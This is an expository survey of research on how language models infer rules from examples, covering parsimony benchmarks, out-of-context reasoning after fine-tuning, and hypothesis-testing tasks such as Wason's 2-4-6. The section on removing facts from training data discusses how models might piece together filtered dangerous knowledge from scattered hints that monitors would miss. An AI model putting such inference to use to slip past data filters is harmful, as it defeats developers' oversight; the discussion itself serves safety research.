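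In the human column, dropping the size principle slightly improved the match with people, which complicates the usual account. Padmanabhan and colleagues' results suggest that the principle's influence on people becomes clearer as they see more examples.

### Simple explanations in invented worlds

In the number game, each candidate is a single rule. Explanations often need several hypotheses, though, and a solver can complicate them by adding more than necessary. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces a benchmark called InAbHyD to measure this. A program generates a tree of categories with made-up names, gives them members and properties, and hides some of the facts. The model sees the remaining facts and a few observations, and must propose hypotheses that explain all the observations.

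In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, every sorple is a dropant and every dropant is a gomper. Angela is also a gomper. The observations are that David, Brian and Angela are rainy. The intended hypothesis is "every gomper is rainy", but "every dropant is rainy" and "Angela is rainy" together also explain the observations.

Sun and Saparov use three scores. Weak accuracy counts every answer that explains all the observations, while strong accuracy counts only those that match the intended hypotheses exactly. The third score measures parsimony:

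q = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per intended hypothesis)

A hypothesis is used once each time it serves as a premise in deriving an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained gets 0. In the example, the intended hypothesis is used three times. In the alternative, the hypothesis about dropants is used twice and the hypothesis about Angela once. The average is 1.5 uses, so q = 1.5/3 = 0.5.

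As a check on this score, three people chose the best of three answers to each of 100 problems. The score agreed with the majority 79% of the time. A simple measure based on length agreed 51% of the time, which suggests that the shortest explanation is often not the one people find best.

With one hidden fact and one level of categories, every model had weak and strong accuracy above 80%. With several hidden facts, adding a second level lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model compared except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 and the number of stated facts from 9 to 14. With four levels and about 47 stated facts, all the models still explained the observations at least 20% of the time, but seldom with the intended hypotheses.

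GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, but their strong accuracy was also well below their weak accuracy and fell faster as the trees grew. Eight worked examples with trees of the same height improved strong accuracy and parsimony on the larger trees, while eight one-level examples made no significant difference.

The most common error at every height was adding unnecessary hypotheses. In the problem above, one model proposed both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy", although the second follows from the first. Other answers reversed a relation (as in "all mammals are cats"), repeated an observation as a hypothesis, or mentioned something not in the problem. GPT-4o sorted the errors into these types, so the counts are approximate.

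A low score on strong accuracy does not always mean bad reasoning. The problem about David, Brian and Angela mentions other kinds of gomper that nobody has observed, and three rainy individuals are weak evidence about all of them. A cautious reasoner might prefer a narrower explanation even if it takes two hypotheses. Redundant hypotheses are harder to defend, because they lengthen the explanation without explaining anything more.

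### Logical rules: models, people and a Bayesian learner

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with people and with a Bayesian learner on 112 rules from an earlier experiment. Each learner sees up to five objects at a time, which vary in size, colour and shape, and says which are "wudsy". It then receives the correct labels before seeing the next set. Thirty-four of the rules combine features of a single object, such as "circle or blue". The other 78 can also involve the rest of the set, as in "same colour as another object".

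The Bayesian learner builds candidate rules from logical operations and weighs each rule by its prior probability and how well it fits the observations. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects and how often the learner ended with the right rule.

| Learner | Single-object rules: labels | Single-object rules: right rule | Other rules: labels | Other rules: right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
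| People | 93.2% | not measured | 79.2% | not measured |
| GPT-4, labels only | 98.7% | not measured | 73.7% | not measured |
| GPT-4, also states its rule | 93.4% | 44.1% | 68.7% | 0% |
| Bayesian learner | 99.4% | 82.4% | 88.1% | 22.7% |

In Loo and colleagues' tests of single-object rules, GPT-4 labelled objects about as well as people did, but more than half of its final rules contradicted at least one label it had already seen. Any rule that fitted all the labels so far counted as right, so GPT-4 had not just picked the wrong rule from several that fitted. Its labels agreed with its own stated rule 96.3% of the time, so it does seem to have been using those rules.

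Even GPT-4's correct rules tended to be long. In one case, the Bayesian learner's rule was "not a circle, or blue". GPT-4's was "blue, or green and not a circle, or a yellow rectangle or triangle", which picks out the same objects but treats each colour separately.

People may not favour short rules as strongly as the Bayesian learner does. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers and tested it on new lists of objects. Its answers accounted for 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, more than the Bayesian learner's did. A version trained on the correct labels was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%. The close match came from training on human answers, so it doesn't show that a language model without that training shares people's preferences.

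*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a Bayesian learner. As in the procedure described earlier, the model proposes rules and a program tests them, but this system also gives a higher prior to rules with shorter English descriptions. On 250 list-transformation rules, it predicted which ones people would find hard, and its predictions with five proposals were much better than those of an earlier system that searched 500,000 programs.

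It also reproduced how the order of examples affects people's inferences. After seeing 30, 31 and 33, people tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and they keep that rule even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they infer "multiples of 3" and disregard the 31. Exact Bayesian reasoning would give the same posterior for both orders, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order does not change the product. But a learner that can keep only a few candidate rules in mind may already have discarded the one that later examples support.

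### Knowledge from training as a prior

Training makes a language model much more likely to generate some hypotheses than others, even though the model has no explicit list of prior probabilities. In the 2024 study *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He tested how much examples add to what a model learned in training. They asked GPT-4o for rules to distinguish, for instance, genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, funny Reddit posts from unfunny ones and X-rays with pneumonia from those without. The prompt described the task and contained either 30 labelled examples or none.

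Averaged over five tasks, GPT-4o's best rule classified new cases with 68.6% accuracy whether or not the prompt contained labelled examples. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the rules were useful, but the examples did not improve them. Swapping the labels on the examples lowered accuracy only to 65.2%, or to 67.5% when each label appeared beside its example. Data were more useful for choosing between rules. When GPT-4o revised its rules after seeing how they ranked on a separate set of labelled cases, accuracy rose to about 70%, with or without examples in the prompt.

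Ignoring swapped labels can be sensible, since someone who knows what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray might suspect that the labels are wrong. But a model that relies this heavily on what it learned in training may also miss a pattern that is real and new.

In science, prior knowledge can help a great deal. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test with 26 equations that describe real processes. GPT-4o found 15 of them when the variables had neutral names such as A, B and C, and 22 when they had familiar abbreviations such as v, m and t for velocity, mass and time. Llama 70B went from 10 to 17, and found all 26 when the prompt also gave the variables' full names.

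A model may recognize an equation from its variable names alone. This helps a scientist who wants the right equation, but it can hide a failure from a researcher testing whether the model can learn from data. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents each of 97 physics problems at four levels of information. The first level includes a full description of the situation, which may let a model deduce the equation from physics it already knows, without induction. At the fourth level, even the variable names are uninformative.

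Neutral names may not stop a model from recalling a famous equation. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B's performance on 100 well-known physics equations with its performance on less familiar problems. On the well-known equations, the model's error dropped sharply rather than gradually, which suggests that it remembered them. The benchmark's own 239 problems include newly invented equations and familiar laws rewritten in unusual forms.

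A prior can also favor the wrong rule, as the usual meaning of the plus sign did in MatheMagic. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22 simulated worlds whose laws deliberately differ from real physics, such as gravity that weakens with distance in an unfamiliar way. The prompt warned that the laws might be different. To pass, a model had to predict the motion of new particles and explain the law correctly. The best models passed only about half of the worlds. They failed most consistently where something was hidden, such as an unseen type of particle or an extra dimension, so misleading knowledge of real physics may only partly explain the failures.

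## Inferring rules from facts scattered across training data

In the tests so far, all the evidence was in the prompt, where a model could compare examples. Evidence can also come from training, but then the model can't refer back to the examples when answering questions about them.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a set of documents, adjusting its parameters slightly after each small batch to make the right responses more probable. Suppose a thousand documents each contain one weak hint about a rule, but none states it. If the prompt at test time contains none of the hints, the model can state the rule only if the adjustments have somehow combined them.

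Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) call this inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots*, where no document states the hidden fact. In earlier work, the documents stated the facts outright. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and tested whether the models would behave as described. The models did worse when they had to combine two documents, for example when the prompt mentioned only the company that had released Pangolin.

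### The five tasks

| Task | Hidden fact | A training document | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) prints 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of functions | The functions in use are x − 1 and 3x | 76 → 75, 45 → 44, −19 → −20 | Which functions could have produced this? |
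| Parity | Which of eight variables are 1 and which are 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One flip came up heads | Is this coin more likely to land heads? |

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on all but the functions task. They ran each experiment several times, changing details such as the code names, the coins' biases or the pair of functions in the mixture. They also varied the documents' wording so that the models would not depend on one template. To test the models, they asked for the hidden fact directly, offered it among several options, or set questions that required using it. With one exception, discussed below, the training data contained no questions of these kinds, and the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

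A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. For most tests, the researchers therefore used a baseline: how often the model gave the same answer when the prompt contained a different name. A model that calls every mystery city Paris is right about one of the five cities but does no better than this baseline. When the model answered in its own words, the baseline could not exceed 1/5 on average for the five cities or about 1/19 for the 19 functions. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the score of the model before fine-tuning.

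### Finding a city from its distances

The locations task used Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos under code names. Each document gave either the distance or the direction between a coded city and a known one. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no document revealed a coded city's identity by mentioning a nearby city. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so a distance in kilometres could be wrong by up to 250 km.

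Two of the sample documents put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. Suppose a third puts it at 6,000 km from Kinshasa. We can compare these with the true distances for four candidates, to the nearest hundred kilometres:

| Candidate | From Sydney (stated: 16,900) | From Santiago (stated: 11,800) | From Kinshasa (stated: 6,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 17,000 ✓ | 11,600 ✓ | 6,000 ✓ |
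| London | 17,000 ✓ | 11,700 ✓ | 6,400 ✗ |
| Madrid | 17,700 ✗ | 10,700 ✗ | 5,300 ✗ |
| Berlin | 16,100 ✗ | 12,500 ✗ | 6,300 ✗ |

The first two documents rule out Madrid and Berlin, and the third rules out London, leaving Paris. Many small towns near Paris would also fit all three documents. The full training set compared each coded city with 500 others, enough for most of the random error to average out.

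We can do this because we see all three distances together. GPT-3.5 saw them at different points among 25,225 documents and was trained only to predict the next distance or direction. It learned to predict distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city a code stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. When asked to pick a common food in City 50337 from five options, with the wrong ones coming from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

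Every prompt, in training and in testing, included an explanation that a company had given codes to cities around the world. This helped the models by narrowing the hypothesis class from every point on the globe to cities, much as the hint about number bases did in SolverLearner.

The model's existing knowledge also acted as a prior. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even if the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues chose large, famous cities for this reason. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

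### Functions, mixtures and parity

In the functions task, each hidden function had a meaningless six-letter name, and a typical document gave its output for a single input. One such pair fits many rules. If f(19) is 6, f might divide by 3 and round down, or it might subtract 13. After fine-tuning on 96,000 documents, GPT-3.5 could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, but it struggled with some, such as 3x + 2.

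The results were uneven even for similar functions. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It had apparently learned that the function adds a small number, without being able to give the correct one. Rarity does not explain such failures, because models in a separate experiment did well on functions as unusual as x + 883.

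Combining two hidden functions was harder still. This is the exception mentioned above, because the researchers had to train the models on combinations of eight of the functions before testing combinations of the rest. Even with this training, the models beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting the two functions' outputs.

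A name such as "City 50337" gives the model something to attach the hidden fact to, but the mixture task provided no name. Each document showed three input–output pairs from one of two functions, chosen at random, without indicating that there were two. A single document could therefore reveal at most one function. The model had to select exactly the two correct functions from a list of five. GPT-3.5 did poorly but better than the baseline, and it also did better than an untrained model at identifying how many functions there were.

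The parity task resembles a logic puzzle. If X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, then either one or all three of the variables are 1, and other sums are needed to tell which. Each of the 32,000 documents gave the parity of a sum of four to six terms. The program that wrote them could pick the same variable more than once, which makes the puzzle slightly easier. In A + A + B + B + C, for example, the repeated terms cancel, so the parity is that of C. About 18% of five-term sums reduce to a single variable in this way. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

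GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on average in all four tasks on which both were tested. In three of them (mixtures, parity and coins), it had learned the training task no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage was in stating and using what it had learned. The two models may differ in many ways besides size. Results for the open-weight Llama 3 on parity were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating the variables' values, and the 70-billion version was better at some of the tasks that used them.

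### Coins

The coin task had four coins with names such as KLS. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. Both biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the experiments and 80% in the other half. Each document reported the result of one flip. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability. The training data contained 1,500 flips of each coin.

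GPT-3.5 learned which side each coin favored and could use this to place a bet, but it failed to tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did well at both. When asked whether a coin's probability was 0.7 or 0.8, every model tended towards 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 coins did so more strongly. The researchers could use this difference to identify which coins each model was trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

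The models also exaggerated the biases when they predicted individual flips. On average, they gave the favoured side of a 0.7 coin a probability of 0.82, and that of a 0.8 coin 0.97. So a model that gives 0.8 for a 0.7 coin may be accurately reporting what it learned. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by scoring the answers against the learned probabilities instead of the true ones. When the models had to write the probability themselves, this raised GPT-4's score but lowered GPT-3.5's, so the check was inconclusive.

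Ordinary training should not produce this error. It minimizes the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, a model that predicts heads with probability q has an average loss of

−0.8 ln(q) − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. At q = 0.97 it is 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing and predicts 50:50. Memorizing the training set would not explain the error either, since heads and tails appear there in the right proportions.

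One possibility is that fine-tuning sharpened the models' outputs, making likely answers more likely still. A simple form of sharpening raises each probability to a power k and rescales:

p → pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k = 2, 0.7 becomes 0.84 and 0.8 becomes 0.94, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. This roughly matches what the models showed, but no single k fits both biased coins. Raising 0.7 to 0.82 requires a k of about 1.8, and raising 0.8 to 0.97 requires about 2.5.

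The mixture task can't show whether the problem is randomness itself or sharpening. The choice between the two functions was also random, and GPT-3.5 learned to reproduce that distribution almost perfectly, but the split was 50:50, which sharpening leaves unchanged. Treutlein and colleagues did not know the cause. They suggested that earlier training on human feedback, which is known to make models' outputs less varied, might have had this effect, or that the fine-tuning service did something OpenAI had not disclosed.

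Later work makes it less likely that randomness is to blame. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models to produce random numbers from stated distributions. One of their methods closely resembles the coin training, because each example contains a single random draw. Most of the models' outputs moved closer to the intended distributions, even for types of distribution left out of the training. Training on random outcomes therefore doesn't necessarily make a model exaggerate them. However, the prompts stated the distribution, so the models had nothing to infer. Repeating the coin task on an open-weight model, with every detail of the training known, would be a more direct test.

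The coin task is also a poor basis for saying that random tasks are harder than deterministic ones. It asks for a precise number that takes over a hundred observations to pin down, while a few input–output pairs are enough to identify most of the functions. The distances in the locations task contained random errors too, and the models still found the cities. A fairer test would use the same hidden facts twice, for instance by giving the wrong parity in a fixed share of the documents. (When the flips are in the prompt instead, models show a different fault, an initial lean towards heads, according to *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025).)

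### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, putting up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little difference.

The comparison favored the fine-tuned models. They had seen thousands of relevant documents, and the researchers did not let the other model reason in writing, the obvious way to combine distances or solve for parities. The researchers also chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, and they did not claim that it is better in general.

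Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that the model mostly generalized better with the documents in the prompt. For example, the documents might state that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model would be asked whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The gap was largest on descriptions of fictional celebrities. When asked to go from the description back to the name, the model was almost always right with the documents in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them.

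Most of these tests are deductive. The answer follows from a single sentence about femp and glon, so there are no scattered hints to combine. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Fine-tuning can combine thousands of weak observations into one fact, yet the model may fail to draw a simple consequence from a fact it has just learned. Lampinen and colleagues partly fixed this by having the model draw such consequences with the documents in its prompt, then adding those consequences to the training data.

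### What changes inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the locations and functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. They trained it with LoRA, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. At any point in a text, these matrices add a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state. The researchers compared the vectors at 40 points in two passages, one of them an unrelated account of the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all lay along the same line.

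Fine-tuning had therefore done something close to adding a steering vector, a single fixed vector that pushes the model's output towards some concept. Wang, Engels and colleagues then trained a single vector directly instead of the matrices, adding it wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well on these two tasks.

They tentatively suggest that the model already has an internal representation of the concept, such as Tokyo or "multiply by 3 and add 2", and that training finds a vector linking the code name to it. The model can then use everything it already associates with the concept. This would explain how a model trained only on distances can answer questions about food. It would also explain the trouble with Ankara, if the representation of a more famous city is easier to link to. The link is not a simple substitution, though, because the trained vectors had little in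 common with the difference between the model's internal states for the real name and the code name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors.

The replication only partly succeeded. When Wang, Engels and colleagues added matrices to every layer, the model was almost unable to state the hidden function or city. It could do so when they trained a single well-chosen layer, probably because this limited overfitting to the training documents. Whether a model can state what its training data imply may therefore depend on technical choices unrelated to the evidence in the data.

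Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, study the deductive counterpart, in which a < b and b < c appear only in the training data and the model must then judge whether a < c. They train only the vectors that represent the new symbols, an even narrower change than Wang and Engels's.

### Removing facts from training data

Treutlein and colleagues studied these toy tasks because they bear on a possible safety measure. A developer might try to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen, by deleting every document that explains it from the training data. The model might still learn it by combining hints from other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory methods. People would also find such knowledge hard to monitor, because it would never be stated in the training data or in a chain of thought.

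The researchers thought it unlikely that 2024 models could piece together dangerous knowledge from scattered hints. The training sets in their experiments contained little besides hints about a few simple facts, whereas in real training data any hints would be mixed with much unrelated text.

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies now do some data filtering. The filter for knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) first checks each document against a list of terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain no more than two of these terms, and the filter keeps them without further review. A list like this catches documents that discuss the subject openly, but it would probably miss one that only contributes a hint.

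If a model still has knowledge that was meant to be filtered out of its training data, it may have read it in passages the filter missed rather than inferred it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted passages often occur inside otherwise harmless documents, where a filter can miss them.

Filtering does make knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that it withstands later fine-tuning better than attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model. They also tried actively suppressing medical knowledge during the original training, after which a one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. But such fine-tuning gives the model the missing material directly, whereas a model inferring it would have only hints. For dangerous knowledge,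 that inference is probably much harder than naming Paris, because a laboratory procedure has many parts that must fit together, and GPT-3.5 could barely combine two functions that it had inferred separately.

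## Choosing which observations to make next

In most of the tests so far, someone else chose the examples and the model had to find a rule that fitted them. Scientists, doctors and programmers looking for a bug also have to decide what to try next. A well-chosen test can rule out many hypotheses at once. But a learner that tries only cases it expects to fit its rule may collect a lot of evidence without discovering that the rule is wrong.

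### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this problem in 1960. Participants learned that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and they tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but people tended to start with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers rising by two".

A natural way to test that hypothesis is to propose 8-10-12. The experimenter says yes, but the participant learns nothing from it, because every triple of even numbers rising by two is also an increasing triple. The triple 1-2-3 is more useful because it doesn't fit the hypothesis, so the experimenter's yes shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

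The table shows the answers that four possible rules predict.

| Test | Even numbers rising by two | Any numbers rising by two | Even numbers in increasing order | Any numbers in increasing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-3-5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2-4-10 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1-2-3 | no | no | no | yes |

If these are the only candidates, 1-3-5 eliminates two of them whatever the answer, and 2-4-10 then identifies the right one. Starting with 1-2-3 is riskier because a yes identifies the rule at once, but a no leaves three candidates.

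If the right rule is among the candidates and the solver can always find a test that splits them evenly, 20 tests are enough to pick it out from 2²⁰, or about a million. But someone who has thought only of "even numbers rising by two" has no other rule to compare it with, and may see no reason to try 1-2-3.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. The six had tried, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted their current hypothesis for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among the others.

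### Which tests can refute a hypothesis

A positive test tries a case that the current hypothesis says fits the rule, and a negative test tries one that it says does not. Psychologists traditionally took the preference for positive tests as a sign of confirmation bias, an irrational tendency to look for support. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that positive tests can also refute a hypothesis, depending on how it overlaps with the true rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, list the five possible cases. Here they are with examples for the rule "increasing numbers", and with the experimenter's answer in brackets:

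| Hypothesis compared with the rule | Example of a hypothesis | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | increasing numbers | none | none |
| Too narrow | even numbers rising by two | none | 1-2-3 (yes) |
| Too broad | any three different numbers | 3-2-1 (no) | none |
| Partly overlapping | three even numbers | 6-4-2 (no) | 1-2-3 (yes) |
| No overlap | decreasing numbers | 3-2-1 (no) | 1-2-3 (yes) |

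Even the right kind of test can fail to refute a wrong hypothesis. For "even numbers rising by two", 3-2-1 is a negative test, but the answer is no, as the hypothesis predicts. The case in the last row should never arise if the solver pays attention, since "decreasing numbers" doesn't fit the original 2-4-6.

A solver can't tell which row applies without knowing the rule, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test. Positive testing works poorly in Wason's task because the rule is so broad that most first guesses are too narrow.

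### FalsifyBench

Bertolazzi and colleagues turned the task into a game about words, because language models have very likely read about 2-4-6. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and has to find the category the rule allows, in this case animals. On each turn it can either state a hypothesis and propose three more items, or guess the rule. A second copy of the same model knows the rule and answers. A wrong guess does not end the game, and the player has at most 20 turns.

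Bertolazzi and colleagues made negative tests necessary by drawing the starting items from a subcategory. The bat, the skimmer and the tarsier are all vertebrates, so a player will probably begin with "vertebrates" or something narrower. Any three vertebrates, such as a trout, a frog and a snake, will then get a yes. To learn that the rule is broader, the player has to try something like a beetle, a crab and a worm. The researchers chose this arrangement because accepted scientific theories have often turned out to be special cases of broader ones, as Newton's mechanics did after relativity. A game whose first guesses were usually too broad would reward positive tests instead.

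Each of 12 models played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without a reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5 Nano found the rule in only 12% of its games. In GPT-5.2-Chat's games, 27% of the tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to find the rule less often (rank correlation −0.78).

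Bertolazzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared individual games while allowing for differences between models. They estimated that when the share of positive tests was ten percentage points higher, the odds of success were about a third lower. Errors by the copy that answered the questions had no clear effect.

These are still correlations. Being unable to think of a broader category may cause a player both to stick to positive tests and to fail, in which case telling it to run negative tests might not help much. A player can also refute a narrow hypothesis by guessing it and being told it is wrong.

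After refuting a hypothesis, the player also has to find a better one. GPT-OSS-120B's tests refuted its current hypothesis more often than GPT-5.2-Chat's did (53% against 50%), yet it solved fewer games. In failed games, nearly all the models spent more of their turns on hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule. They also turned to hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one of these in 92% of its failed games. This may be more a result of failing than a cause, since a failed game lasts the full 20 turns and a player with no good ideas left still has to try something.

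### Telling models to try the opposite

We can get better evidence of cause and effect by changing how a model tests its hypotheses and seeing whether it then succeeds more often. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with the number version of the task. They used various hidden rules and chose starting triples that fitted several of them. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

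They tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people:

- Think-in-Opposites: pick one property of the last triple and build a new triple that is opposite in that respect. After 2-4-6, this might mean trying odd numbers or a decreasing sequence.
- Dual-Goal: look for two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The feedback on each triple is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

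Dual-Goal turns a triple that would have received a "no" into an example of something the model is looking for. The table gives average success rates calculated from the published results. Three Qwen3 models appear in both rows because the researchers ran them both with reasoning on and with it off.

| Models | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
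| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both instructions helped the reasoning models. Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 61% with Think-in-Opposites, and its ratio of negative to positive tests rose from 0.14 to 0.54. With reasoning switched off, the same model fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal, perhaps because it could not keep track of two rules without reasoning.

More negative testing doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. Switching on reasoning improved all three Qwen3 models but made their tests more one-sided. QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with the Think-in-Opposites instruction, although its ratio of negative to positive tests barely changed (0.36 to 0.37). The instruction may also help by making the tests more varied.

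The ratio is an imperfect measure of good testing because some of the hidden rules are narrow. If the rule is "all prime numbers" and the model believes "all positive", only a positive test such as 4-6-8 can show the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's measure, arguing that their rules are generally broad.

They also trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests that the same models had chosen under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, but without the instruction in the prompt. The trained models did about as well on new rules as the originals did with the instruction. They also improved on a different task, finding which objects switch on a machine, but by less than when the prompt contained the instruction.

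More surprisingly, the training seemed to help with mathematics. When the researchers told the 8-billion-parameter model that its answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times, it solved 60% of the problems in the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 33% before the training. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Changing one thing at a time

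In the 2-4-6 task each answer is a yes or a no. When the answer is a number, a single test can teach more, but the learner has to be able to interpret it. Take the hidden equation D = A + B/C, and suppose the first measurement uses A = 3, B = 8 and C = 2, which gives D = 7. These are some possible next measurements:

| A | B | C | D | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 | Adding 1 to A adds 1 to D |
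| 3 | 12 | 2 | 9 | Adding 4 to B adds 2 to D |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 | Doubling C lowers D by 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 7 | Hard to say |

In the last row, all three variables have changed and their effects cancel out. The measurement would still refute D = A + B + C, but it reveals little about what any one variable does. Science teachers call the method in the first three rows "controlling variables".

In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, seven models chose measurements of this kind to discover 174 equations with three to five variables. The researchers examined three of the models' choices by hand. Without guidance or worked examples, only 22% of the measurements changed a single variable, and the rest changed several or repeated an earlier measurement. When the prompt told the models to change one variable at a time and describe each effect, 92% of the measurements changed a single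 variable.

Guidance raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 13% to 25% and Qwen2.5 32B's from 6% to 20%, but GPT-4o's only from 16% to 20%. The guided version also used a program to give the model feedback on whether its proposed equation was right, which may explain part of the gain.

Better measurements alone did not enable the models to solve most of the equations. In a separate condition, the researchers supplied measurements that changed one variable at a time, so the models only had to work out the equation. Without worked examples, none of the seven models solved more than 17% of the equations. They often noticed that D rose when A rose but did not work out by how much. They also returned to equations they had already proposed, in up to 44% of the runs examined for one model. All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, and none was a reasoning model.

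### Rules that change without warning

In the tasks above, the learner's observations stay valid throughout. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them more recent, in settings where the hidden rule changes partway through without warning.

Suppose the model has to decide how thoroughly to inspect batches of products, on a scale of four levels. At first, the right level is higher when the machine runs hot and when the batch is large. Later, humidity matters instead of temperature, and larger batches need less inspection than smaller ones. The model can invent batches and see how well each level would work for them, and it decides how many of these probes to make. Between probes, it chooses levels for real batches, and those choices determine its score.

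The score is 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the best action. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 67.3%, GPT-6 Sol 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9%. DeepSeek made the most probes, averaging 113 per run, compared with 88 for Gemini.

Wang, Lai and colleagues then varied the set-up to find out what was holding the models back:

| Change to the set-up | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
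| The rule never changes | +6.2 points |
| Past real cases stay visible, along with their results | +9.4 points |
| The model must make a minimum number of probes | −2.0 points |

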